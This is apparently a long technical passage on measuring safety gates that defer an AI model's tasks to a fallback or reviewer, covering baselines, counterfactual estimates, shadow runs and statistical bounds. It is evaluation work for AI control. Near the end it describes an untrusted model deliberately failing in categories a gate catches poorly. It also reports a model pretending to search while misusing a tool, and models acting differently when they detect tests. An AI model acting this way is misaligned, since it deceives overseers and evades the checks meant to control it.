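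In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account greatly reduced costs when reviewers couldn't keep up. It made no difference when reviewers finished every question before the next arrived. In the model, reviewers are always right, which is optimistic given how often testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

For a safety gate, the natural extension is to add a price for the reviewer's time:

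*defer to a person if λ × harm avoided > usefulness lost + price of review*

With λ at 10, deferring task Q gains 0.10 and loses 0.05, for a net gain of 0.05. The gate should send Q to a person if the penalty for using review is below 0.05, and keep it with the capable model if the penalty is higher. The penalty rises as the review queue grows, so the gate might defer Q on a quiet morning but not on a busy afternoon.

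This flexibility is risky if the harm budget is strict. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system has to return the language model's answer when the queue is full. A safety gate built the same way would let dangerous actions through when its reviewers were busiest. If staying within the budget requires 80 deferrals a day and the reviewers can handle 50, no value of λ can satisfy both limits. The operator then has to send the other 30 to a weaker model, refuse them or delay them, and count the resulting loss of usefulness.

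## Against which baselines should a deferring system be compared?

A system that solves 79% of its tasks within its harm budget may be very good or not worth running, depending on what the operator could have had without a gate. Four baselines are useful for comparison. The capable model alone gives the usefulness available with no deferral. The fallback alone is usually the safest simple option, so a gate that gives up more safety than it gains in usefulness isn't worth running. Random deferral sends the same share of tasks to the fallback as the gate does, but picks them at random. A perfect gate chooses between the models knowing how both would have done on every task.

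### The line between the two models

As the rate of random deferral rises from 0 to 100%, a system's expected usefulness moves in a straight line from the capable model's usefulness to the fallback's. Random deferral can reach any point on this line without a gate, so only a system's distance from the line reflects how well its gate chooses which tasks to defer. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, deferring a random 100 leaves 770 solved on average. The gate that defers easy tasks is 25 solved tasks above the line, and the one that defers hard tasks is 30 below it.

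A single random choice of tasks won't land exactly on the line. If the fallback solves 50 tasks that the capable model fails, deferring a random 100 loses 30 solved tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Both gates are far outside that range. On a test of only 100 tasks, deferring a random ten would lose 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so even a gate that lost none might have done so by chance. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that divides coding tasks between a cheap model and an expensive one. To show how much results could vary by chance, it shuffles the system's choices among the tasks 400 times and plots the average and spread next to the real results.

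A safety gate can lose more usefulness than random deferral at the same rate and still be worth having, because it can also reduce harm more. Suppose the capable model does harm on 2% of tasks and the fallback on 0.2%. Deferring a random 10% of tasks only cuts harm to 1.82%. If the gate that defers hard tasks cuts it to 0.5%, random deferral would have to send 83% of tasks to the fallback to match it, and would lose 25 points of usefulness instead of 6. Comparing at the same deferral rate shows whether the gate picks tasks where deferral loses more usefulness than average, and comparing at the same harm rate shows whether the gate's safety benefit justifies the usefulness it loses.

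Random deferral makes sense as a policy only when both harm and usefulness matter. As Bhatti and Vaddina point out, the expected harm of a random mix is linear in each model's share, so if only harm mattered, no mix could beat using the safer model alone.

### Share of gap kept

To compare systems built from different models, an evaluator can put usefulness on a scale where the fallback alone scores 0 and the capable model alone scores 1:

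*share of gap kept = (system − fallback) ÷ (capable model − fallback)*

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) calls this the performance gap recovered. Its routers learned from people's votes between pairs of anonymous chatbots to predict when an expensive model such as GPT-4 would give a better answer than a cheap one.

| System | Tasks deferred | Tasks solved | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
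| Capable model alone | 0 | 800 | 100% |
| Gate that defers easy tasks | 100 | 795 | 98% |
| Random deferral (average) | 100 | 770 | 90% |
| Gate that defers hard tasks | 100 | 740 | 80% |
| Fallback alone | 1,000 | 500 | 0% |

Under random deferral, the share of the gap kept always equals coverage, so at 90% coverage, results of 98% and 80% should be compared with 90%. The share kept also has to be reported next to the harm rate, because a system that never defers keeps the whole gap but gains no safety. Ong and colleagues note a similar problem with routers: one that always calls the strong model gets a perfect score but saves no money.

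They therefore add two measures that account for how often the strong model is used. The first averages the share of the gap kept over all levels of use, from never calling the strong model to always calling it. They approximate it with ten levels. Random deferral scores 0.5. Like the area measures for risk-coverage curves, this average weights every deferral rate equally, including rates that nobody would choose.

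The second is the call-performance threshold, the smallest share of queries the strong model has to answer for the system to keep a given share of the gap. In the paper's illustration, the strong model has to answer about 37% of queries to keep half of the gap, compared with 50% under random deferral. A safety operator would want to keep much more than half. To keep 95%, random deferral could send only 5% of tasks to the fallback, while the gate that defers easy tasks can send at least 10%.

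Son and colleagues use a similar area but measure cost in money instead of calls. Their cheap model takes a few exploratory steps on every task before the system decides whether to hand it over, and those steps cost money even if the expensive model then starts again. They score a result on the straight line between the two models as 0, and the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost as 1. The plain area under a straight line is 0.5, which implies that they rescaled it, perhaps by doubling the area and subtracting 1. With that rescaling, their best score of 0.780 on a standard coding benchmark would correspond to a plain area of 0.89, so it isn't directly comparable with an average from *RouteLLM*. A safety evaluator could draw the same kind of curve with harm in place of money.

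At some thresholds, SWE-Router solved more tasks than the expensive model alone, because the cheap model solved some that the expensive one failed. The share of the gap kept can therefore exceed 100%. It was about 113% in the earlier test on research articles, where deferring 10% of answers raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%.

### When the two models are nearly equal

The smaller the gap between the two models, the more a small change in the deferring system's score moves the share of the gap it keeps. On FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points, a one-point change in score moves the share by 28 percentage points. On the robotics benchmark, where the lead is 25.5 points, the same change moves it by only 4 percentage points.

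If the fallback is slightly better than the capable model, the share of the gap kept can be nonsense. Suppose the capable model solves 790 tasks, the fallback solves 800, and the system solves 780, fewer than either. The share is then −20 ÷ −10, or 200%.

Chance alone can produce this reversal. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 tasks, the capable model solves on average about 100 that the fallback fails, and the fallback solves about 90 that the capable model fails. The capable model is then better by 10 tasks on average, but the measured difference would have a standard deviation of about 14 tasks, so the fallback would often score higher. Scores can change even when the same questions are repeated. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions with identical settings, and 5.37% of the individual scores changed.

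*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) treats this kind of ratio as a secondary measure for the same reason, and says that any confidence interval for it has to recalculate the numerator and denominator together. When the models are close, the usefulness cost in points is easier to interpret.

### How close a real gate can get to a perfect one

A system whose gate has perfect hindsight can solve more tasks than the capable model alone. Suppose the fallback solves 50 tasks that the capable model fails. A perfect gate that defers 100 tasks would defer those 50 and another 50 on which the models do equally well. The system would then solve 850 tasks, 50 more than the capable model alone. With a harm budget, the perfect gate is the one that loses the least usefulness while staying within the budget.

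Part of a perfect gate's advantage is luck that no real gate could predict. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of solving any given task. On average, 75% of tasks will be solved by at least one model, so a perfect gate scores 75%. But nothing about a task indicates which model will solve it, so the best real gate scores 50%.

Shihab and colleagues distinguish three gains over the best single model: the gain from choosing a model for each question in hindsight, the most any rule could gain using only the information available before any model answers, and the gain a trained router achieves. They tested eight small open models on four benchmarks. Choosing in hindsight would have gained 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router that saw only the question gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5–14.4% of the hindsight gain. After accounting for having picked the best of eleven policies,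 they could not establish that any of them beat the best single model.

Choosing with hindsight helps more when there are more models to choose from, so these percentages don't carry over to a system with one capable model and one fallback. They do suggest that a large distance from the perfect gate is weak evidence of a bad gate. Comparison with random deferral is a better test of the gate. The perfect gate is mainly useful for showing the most that a better gate could gain, since there is no point in building one if that gain is small.

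### What the routing gap consists of

In an August 2026 study, Lee examined which questions make up the gap between the best single model and perfect routing. The 294 questions covered seven types of task in three languages, and a question counted as solved only if a model answered it correctly in both runs. The best single model solved 245 questions and at least one model solved 274, a gap of 29. Assigning each type of task to its best model recovered 21 of those 29. Assigning models by both type and language recovered two more, which left only six for a router that examines each question individually.

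Lee chose the best model for each task type using the same questions that scored the result, which overstates how well such a table would do on new questions. Each type also came from a single source, so the pattern could reflect differences between datasets instead of kinds of work. On the first run alone, choosing by task type recovered 19 of 31 missing questions. The broad finding still seems plausible, because picking a model for each task type is much easier than predicting which model will answer a particular question correctly.

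A gate may do well or badly just because of the subjects it flags. A stricter baseline controls for this by deferring at random within each type of task, at the gate's own rate for that type. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks are about biology, and the capable model leads the fallback by 50 percentage points on those and 25 on the rest. A gate that defers 100 biology tasks and loses 50 solved tasks does much worse than deferring 100 tasks at random from the whole set, which loses 30 on average. But deferring 100 random biology tasks also loses 50 on average. The gate's choices within biology are therefore no worse than chance, so the operator should look for a fallback that is better at biology or reconsider how readily the gate flags the subject.

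Lee also cites a finding from Lu and colleagues' *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. "Hard" queries made up 11.1–35.4% of each benchmark but accounted for 69.9–90.8% of the gap between the routers and perfect routing. Routers trailed perfect routing by 62 to 87 points on hard queries and by 2 to 6 points on easy ones.

This concentration results partly from the definition of a hard query, which depends in part on whether the strongest model gets the query wrong. A router that always chose the strongest model could fall short of perfect routing only on queries that model gets wrong, and the routers in the study chose it most of the time. The figures therefore don't show that difficulty in general causes the gap.

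The routers chose models for hard queries in almost the same proportions as for all queries, although the strongest model was rarely the right choice for the hard ones. Two routers could disagree on up to 70% of queries and still have nearly equal accuracy, because each was right about as often as the other on the disputed queries. Ten times more training data, a larger text encoder and full retraining together raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. Two safety gates could similarly defer quite different tasks at the same usefulness cost, so agreement between gates is weak evidence of which is better.

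### Baselines chosen after seeing the answers

A comparison can also be unfair if the evaluator picks the baseline using the same questions that are used for the comparison. Suppose ten models are all right 80% of the time, and an evaluator tests them on 100 questions. The best of the ten will score about 86% by luck. If the evaluator then compares a router with that model on the same questions, the router has to beat 86%, even though the model would be expected to get only 80% on new questions. Shihab and colleagues prove that, on average, this practice makes the gap between the best single model and perfect routing look too small.

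Bhatti and Vaddina measured this bias for harm in the October 2026 paper *False Floors*. The title refers to a harm rate that looks like the lowest a single model can achieve, but that an operator could reach only by using the test results to choose the model. They mainly used 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests, and compared the model that did the least harm on the test requests with the one that did the least harm on separate training requests.

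When they split the requests at random, choosing on the test data lowered the baseline's harm rate by only 0.3 to 3.0 points. When the test requests came from categories absent from the training data, it lowered the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points. Held-out categories are closer to what a safety gate has to handle, since a gate is needed in large part for new kinds of request. The table shows average harm rates from another of their runs with held-out categories.

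| Models available | Best single model, chosen on test data | Best single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks harmful compared with the first baseline but helpful compared with the second. The last row has a zero because, with 44 models to choose from, every test group had at least one that did no harm.

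In the harm version of the cost identity, the router's advantage over a baseline model is its deferral rate times its edge. The deferral rate is the share of requests that the router moves from the baseline to another model, and the edge is the baseline's harm rate minus the router's on those requests. With all 44 models available, the router moved every request in two of the five test groups away from the baseline chosen without test data, and none in the other three. This is a deferral rate of 40% when the groups are weighted equally. The edge was 7.7 points, so the router's overall harm rate was 3.1 points lower than the baseline's. Against the baseline chosen on test data, the edge was −10.2 points, meaning that the router did more harm than that baseline on the requests it moved.

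The router had also simply picked a different single model for each of those two groups. When categories were held out, choosing one model by its predicted harm accounted for at least 98% of the router's average gain over the honest baseline, for pools of every size. In a similar check on cascades, 13 did less harm than the honest baseline for the same planned budget without losing usefulness. The reduction in harm came from the cheap model in 12 of them and from handing over difficult cases in only one. A deferring system needs the same comparison with each of its models used alone.

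The size of the bias varies a lot. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and a fourth passed a test they added later. On the routing benchmark whose practice prompted the study, choosing the baseline in hindsight made no difference with all 20 models. Even on the main dataset, the 11.3-point difference fell to 1.2 points when they used only one of the two automated judges. Under random splits, the router beat even the baseline chosen on test data. The bias is therefore a serious risk when new requests differ from old ones, but a minor one otherwise.

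An operator who fixes the capable model and the fallback before testing mostly avoids this problem. But if the operator tries several fallbacks or thresholds and reports whichever did best on the test tasks, the problem returns and favours the deferring system. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned their own router on the test set, it won for every number of models they tested.

Judging a baseline on harm alone can also hide a loss of usefulness. Among the 44 models, the one that did the least harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A gate that does more harm than that model could still be the better choice if it lets users get more done.

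The fallback can determine whether a change makes the system safer. Using logs of agents that met malicious instructions, Bhatti and Vaddina simulated a system that hands a task to a fallback whenever the first model does not report a problem. When an attacker in the simulation made the first model report problems less often, total harm fell by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because more tasks went to the fallbacks and one of those was unusually resistant. Without that fallback, harm rose by 2.3 to 8.9 points. The first model's rate of reporting problems was the same in both cases, so that rate could not be used to predict whether harm would rise or fall. The simulation assumes that the handover comes before the first model has acted and that the fallback starts afresh, so a live system could behave differently.

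## How can the loss be estimated when only one model's answer is seen?

An evaluator can run both models on every benchmark task, but a live service normally runs only one. Suppose a gate sends a bug to the fallback instead of the capable model, and the fallback fixes it in 40 minutes. The log records the fix but not what the capable model would have done, so the evaluator can't calculate the gap on that task from the log alone.

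The missing result is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different decision. Courts have the same problem because, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, they learn whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases that defendant before trial. Developers of model routers can avoid the problem in testing because benchmark logs often hold every model's score on every question. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) hides all but the chosen model's score during training, so the router learns only from what a live service would record.

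Estimates of the loss can be wrong if they assume that the capable model would do as well on deferred tasks as on the tasks it keeps. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the gate that defers easy tasks sends 100 of them to the fallback. The fallback solves 90% of these and the capable model would have solved 95%, so deferral lowers usefulness by 0.5 points. The capable model solves 705 of the 900 tasks it keeps, or 78%. Assuming the same rate on the deferred tasks would make deferral appear to raise usefulness by 1.2 points.

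### When both answers exist

Some gates read the capable model's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the operator can save the rejected answers and grade them later. Other gates read only the request. When they defer, the capable model never produces an answer to grade.

Palomba and colleagues cover both situations for a model that defers to people. They treat each case as having two potential outcomes, the model's result and the person's, and define the effect of deferral as the difference between them. If the model's answers to deferred cases are available, the average effect is people's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. This is the gap in the cost identity with its sign reversed.

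They tested seven methods of building a deferring system on one synthetic and four real datasets, at a range of thresholds. That made 665 statistical tests, so they counted an effect as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.00008. The table shows results for the most accurate system on each dataset.

| Dataset | Cases deferred (target) | People's advantage on deferred cases (points) | Significant? |
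|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10% | 41.7 | Yes |
| Hate speech | 10% | 29.5 | Yes |
| Everyday images | 10% | 26.5 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 | Yes |
| Galaxies | 10% | 9.6 | No |

Choosing the best of seven systems on each dataset probably makes the effects look somewhat too large. On the galaxy dataset, the system's accuracy rose slightly when it deferred 10% of cases, but the p-value was 0.036, which is weak evidence after so many tests.

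An average can also hide differences between groups. On the chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for men. The effect for women was smaller and not significant, and Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That conclusion seems too strong, because the test set had only about 180 deferred X-rays. If half were from women, the averages imply a benefit of about 16 points for them, and a sample that small could easily fail to confirm it under such a strict standard. An operator could make the same comparison between, say, biologists and other customers, but would need enough deferred tasks from each group.

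### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If the capable model never answered the deferred tasks, an evaluator can use a regression discontinuity, a method that dates from a 1960 study of public recognition and scholarships. Suppose a gate defers every task with a risk score of 70 or more. Tasks that score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, but the capable model handles one and the fallback handles the other. The evaluator fits one curve to the capable model's success rate below 70 and another to the fallback's success rate above it, then compares the two curves at 70. If the capable model's curve reaches 72% there and the fallback's reaches 60%, the estimated loss at the threshold is 12 percentage points.

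This is the right number for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. Deferring ten fewer tasks in every 1,000 would gain about 1.2 solved tasks, which the operator can weigh against the extra harm. If accuracy were all that mattered, the best threshold would be where the gap is zero.

The gap at the threshold can't be used as an estimate of the average gap across all deferred tasks. When the best system on Palomba and colleagues' synthetic data deferred 80% of cases, people were 19.9 points more accurate than the model across the deferred cases, but 35.6 points less accurate at the threshold. Deferral raised the system's accuracy by about 16 points, whereas multiplying the threshold gap by the deferral rate would have given an estimated loss of 28 points. People's lower accuracy at the threshold did correctly indicate that the system was deferring too much.

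The method also needs a lot of data, because it relies mainly on cases near the threshold. Most of the estimates on the four real datasets were not significant. A busy live service would have less trouble getting enough data.

Regression discontinuity assumes that each decision-maker's expected accuracy does not jump as the score crosses the threshold. This assumption can fail if a reviewer tries harder on a case after learning that the model deferred it. It can also fail if users reword requests that would have scored just above the threshold, because the tasks on either side may then no longer be alike. A gate that gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 10 also causes a problem, because no cases fall just below the threshold.

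Evaluators can't test the assumption directly, but they can look for signs that it is false. Palomba and colleagues checked whether the number of cases jumped at the threshold, and whether the method found effects where there should be none, such as at made-up thresholds or on randomly generated outcomes. The galaxy data failed the checks for made-up thresholds and for jumps in the number of cases because most of its scores were bunched around one value. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

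An operator who has run the same gate at two thresholds can learn more, because tasks that scored between the two thresholds went to the capable model in one period and to the fallback in the other. Comparing the periods gives the gap between the models for that whole range of scores, provided that the models stayed the same and any change in the mix of tasks affected the results equally across the range.

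### Letting a few deferred cases through at random

Another approach is to let the capable model handle a small random share of the cases that the gate would otherwise defer. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) uses such exceptions to estimate how accurate a classifier would be if it could never abstain. For the estimate to be valid, the decision to abstain must depend on the right answer only through the input, which is true if the classifier has never seen the test data. Every kind of input must also have some chance of getting an answer, because if the classifier always abstains on some kind of input, the data contain no evidence of how accurate it would be on those inputs.

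Suppose a service defers 10,000 of its 100,000 monthly tasks but sends a random 200 of them (2%) to the capable model anyway. The capable model solves 140 of the 200, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the fallback solves 10% of the tasks it receives, the gap is about 60 points. Because the service defers a tenth of its tasks, the usefulness cost is a tenth of the gap, or about 6 points, with a margin of about 0.6 points. A fairly rough estimate of the gap is therefore enough when the deferral rate is low.

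Choe and colleagues improve on this simple average by also predicting each result from similar cases:

*estimate for a case = predicted result + (actual result − predicted result) ÷ chance of getting an answer*

The second term applies only to cases that got an answer. Suppose the kept tasks predict that the capable model would solve 80% of the deferred ones, but it solves only 70% of the exceptions. Each exception represents 50 deferred tasks, so the correction lowers the estimate to 70%. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the chances are accurate.

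In simulations with 2,000 cases, 95% confidence intervals based on predictions alone missed the true difference between two classifiers 91% of the time. The doubly robust intervals missed it 5% of the time, as intended, and were half as wide as intervals based only on the chances of seeing an answer. But when simple linear models were used to estimate both the predictions and the chances, the doubly robust intervals missed every time. An operator who sets the chance of an exception avoids this failure because they know that chance exactly.

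Palomba and colleagues object that random decisions are impractical or unethical in a deferring system. This objection is strong for a safety gate. If one in ten flagged tasks would end in harm, as in the Gate 1 example, those 200 exceptions would cause about 20 harmful incidents. An operator might accept that if the worst outcome were an overwritten scratch file, but not if it were a leak of the company's source code. Limiting exceptions to low-stakes tasks is safer, but the result then applies only to those tasks.

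Without exceptions or further assumptions, the log can only narrow the loss to a range. The gate that defers 100 hard tasks out of 1,000 sends them to a fallback that solves 10. The capable model might have solved anywhere from none to all 100, so the usefulness cost is between −1 and 9 points. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies similar ranges for the risk of very bad outcomes. It calculates how much uncertainty each additional result would remove and ranks cases by that amount per unit of cost. An operator could choose which deferred tasks to investigate in the same way.

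### What a shadow run can replace

In a shadow run, the operator runs the capable model on a deferred task without letting its output take effect. Choe and colleagues propose a similar method for audits, in which regulators would require vendors to show evaluators what a classifier would have decided on an agreed share of the cases it declined. They cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say found 16 incidents in which the system handed control to the driver seconds before a crash. A measure of only what happened under the system's control would have missed those crashes.

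If the operator picks deferred tasks for shadow runs at random, the arithmetic for random exceptions still applies, and no flagged action reaches a live system. A shadow run is as good as a real one for a question with a written answer, but for an agent that runs commands, its accuracy depends on how closely the sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's working environment, matches the real environment.

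The best public evidence on how well such copies work comes from forecasting misbehaviour rather than measuring usefulness. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an older model, removing its last response and having an unreleased model write a new one. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search, and that it did this 21 times as often as forecast.

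To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its live behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator can run the same check by having the capable model repeat some of its non-deferred tasks in the sandbox. If it solves 80% live but only 65% in the sandbox, its sandbox results on deferred tasks are probably too low as well.

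Tools are the hardest part to simulate. Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased model live access could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what chance would give, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

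Simulated results can be convincing but wrong. If a simulated test suite passes where the real one would have failed, the shadow run counts an unsolved task as solved. The original run is also less useful for the simulation when the new model takes a different path, which is likely when a stronger model replaces a weaker one.

Shadow runs on real tasks are harder for models to recognise as tests than benchmarks are. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all benchmark tasks as evaluations. This is an advantage if a model that isn't fully trusted behaves differently when it detects a test.

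### Long tasks with side effects

Like the rule for meeting a harm budget, these methods assume that deferring one case doesn't change the result of another. This is often false when the cases are steps in an agent's task. To measure the loss from deferring a step, the operator therefore has to compare how the whole task ends with and without the deferral, rather than just the two models' next commands.

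The comparison should start at the first deferral, because the task would have gone the same way without the gate until then. The operator can save a copy of the files and conversation at that point, let the fallback continue the live task, and later run the capable model from the copy to the end with no gate. The difference between the two final results estimates the gate's effect on that task, including the effect of any later deferrals.

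Some tasks can't be copied. If the capable model would have emailed a supplier, for example, the outcome depends on a reply the supplier never sent. Simulating that reply means guessing, and every later step depends on the guess. Williams and colleagues simulated only the next response in a conversation, so their results don't show how quickly such errors accumulate over a long task. Where a shadow run isn't credible, the operator can give a range for the loss instead of a single estimate. If 20 of the 100 deferred tasks can't be copied, the capable model might have succeeded on anywhere from none to all of them, so the range for the usefulness cost over 1,000 tasks widens by 2 percentage points.

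Even a perfect sandbox gives only one of many possible results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Repeated runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and some variation remained even when the model always chose its most likely next word. In sets of five attempts, one agent had both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks, and an agent built on the strongest of the three models did on about 27%.

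A single shadow run can't establish that deferral caused a particular task to fail, since the capable model might have failed on another attempt. It can still contribute to an accurate estimate of the average loss. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, which makes sense for a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks. An operator with thousands of deferred tasks and enough compute for 200 shadow runs would get a more precise average from 200 different tasks than from 40 tasks run five times each. Repeated runs are more useful when there are few deferred tasks, or when the operator wants to know which kinds of task the fallback handles badly.

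## How should safety be stated when failures are rare or chosen?

Serious harm is much rarer than lost usefulness. A capable model behind a good gate may finish an entire test without one harmful action, and the evaluator then has to infer how safe a live service would be. That inference depends on how long the test was and on whether failures happen by chance or the model chooses when to fail.

### What a clean test rules out

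Suppose a system completes 300 independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰). The evaluator can therefore exclude failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule to surgeons based on the same reasoning. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, the upper limit on the risk is 3/*n*.

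A failure rate just under 1% would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 live tasks. If *N* tasks are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Test tasks, all without failure | Highest rate not excluded | Failures in 10,000 live tasks at that rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
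| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |

An operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a run of live tasks has less than a 5% chance of any failure, the operator needs about 58 times as many failure-free trials as there will be live tasks.

If the test contains failures, the evaluator can use an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. The upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 300 tasks gives a bound of 1.6%, and three give 2.6%. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, has zero width when there are no failures, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that approximate methods can't be applied in that case. Anthropic's coding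 gate missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, which gives an exact 95% interval for the miss rate of about 8% to 30%.

These bounds require independent trials. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every test episode. If an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each and failure depends mainly on the task, the 300 results give little more information than 30 independent trials would, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%.

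A clean test record can also support very different safety claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure in live use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones, where a test agent has failed all ten attempts at each. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports this for up to 169 milestone attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures rely on the untested assumption that the agent's chances of passing a milestone are never better in live use than in the prepared test states.

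Running hundreds of thousands of tests is often impractical. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures from a smaller test. They estimate how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful output, even if it didn't produce one, then fit a trend to the ten riskiest prompts and extrapolate it. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough for an early warning but not for a guarantee. The method also assumes that live prompts resemble the test prompts.

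### Thresholds with a guaranteed bound

An operator who tries many thresholds on the same test data and keeps the one that looks best tends to underestimate the risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) corrects for this. Its method sorts the test cases by confidence and searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the exact binomial bound on selective risk below a target. It uses binary search, so it checks only about 13 thresholds for 5,000 cases. It splits the permitted chance of error equally among those checks, so the final bound still holds with the stated confidence.

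On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the method accepted almost 60% of images and guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the right label would be missing from the model's top five guesses for at most 2% of those accepted. On a simpler image set, it accepted 78% of images and guaranteed an error rate of at most 1%.

Searching over thresholds loosens the bound, which matters most when failures are rare. If a gate accepts 9,000 of 10,000 test cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among accepted cases is 0.033% for one threshold fixed in advance. Searching 14 thresholds raises it to 0.063%. *Learn then Test* (2021) also uses exact binomial bounds to control selective error, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies them to language models that grade answers.

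*When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 study of chemical identification, used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. The error rate on separate test data stayed below the target at every setting. When the system had to place the right molecule among its top 20 candidates, its error rate without any rejection was about 52%, so it could meet a 50% target while keeping up to 87% of cases. When the top candidate had to be right, the system succeeded only 13% of the time without rejection, and the method could give guarantees for just a small subset of cases.

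*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) handles losses of different sizes, not only right and wrong answers. Applied to a gate, it picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies:

*(total loss on the calibration cases + largest possible loss on one case) ÷ (number of calibration cases + 1) ≤ harm budget*

The extra term stands in for the next case, whose loss is unknown. With 999 calibration cases, a budget of 1% and a loss of 1 for each failure, the gate may let through at most nine harmful cases. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs at least 9,999 calibration cases even if no harmful case gets through.

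That is fewer than the 30,000 clean trials above because the guarantee is weaker. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so a particular gate can exceed the budget. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound applies to the particular threshold chosen, with a stated confidence.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the conditions on the losses: they are bounded, a more cautious choice never increases them, and the most cautious choice meets the target. A harmful fallback can violate the last two. If the weaker model sometimes deletes files, deferring more tasks to it can increase total harm, and deferring everything may still miss the target.

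All these guarantees also assume that live cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose 1% of the accepted calibration cases are of an unusual kind that fails 20% of the time, and the rest fail 0.1% of the time, so the overall failure rate among accepted cases is 0.3%. If the unusual kind grows to 10% of accepted cases, the rate rises to 2.1%, seven times as high, although neither the model nor the gate has changed. Recalibrating on recent cases helps with gradual changes, but only after enough new failures have occurred to measure.

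### When the model chooses where to fail

A capable model that is not fully trusted might behave well on nearly every task and deliberately fail on a few. The mix of failures can then change even when the mix of tasks stays the same.

Suppose a gate catches 95% of failures in a test that spreads them evenly across tasks. It catches only 20% in one category, which holds 5% of the tasks, and about 99% elsewhere. If all the failures fall in the weak category, 80% of them get past the gate instead of 5%. If half do, about 40% get past. The 95% figure is correct for accidental failures that resemble those in the test, but it is no guarantee against a model that can choose where to fail.

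A model that behaves well on all 30,000 test tasks could still fail on purpose later, and the binomial bound holds only if failures are as likely in live use as in the test. Testing the gate on a fixed set of known dangerous actions avoids part of this problem, because the catch rate then doesn't depend on how the capable model behaves during the test.

The evaluator still has to find the weak category. A test with 1,000 failures has only 50 in that category, and catching 10 of them gives a 95% interval of 10% to 34% for the true catch rate. When an evaluator checks many small categories, some will also look weak by chance. If there are 20 categories of 50 failures each, and the true catch rate is 95% in all of them, the lowest measured rate will be 88% or less more than half the time. An evaluator should therefore confirm a suspected weak category with new test cases.

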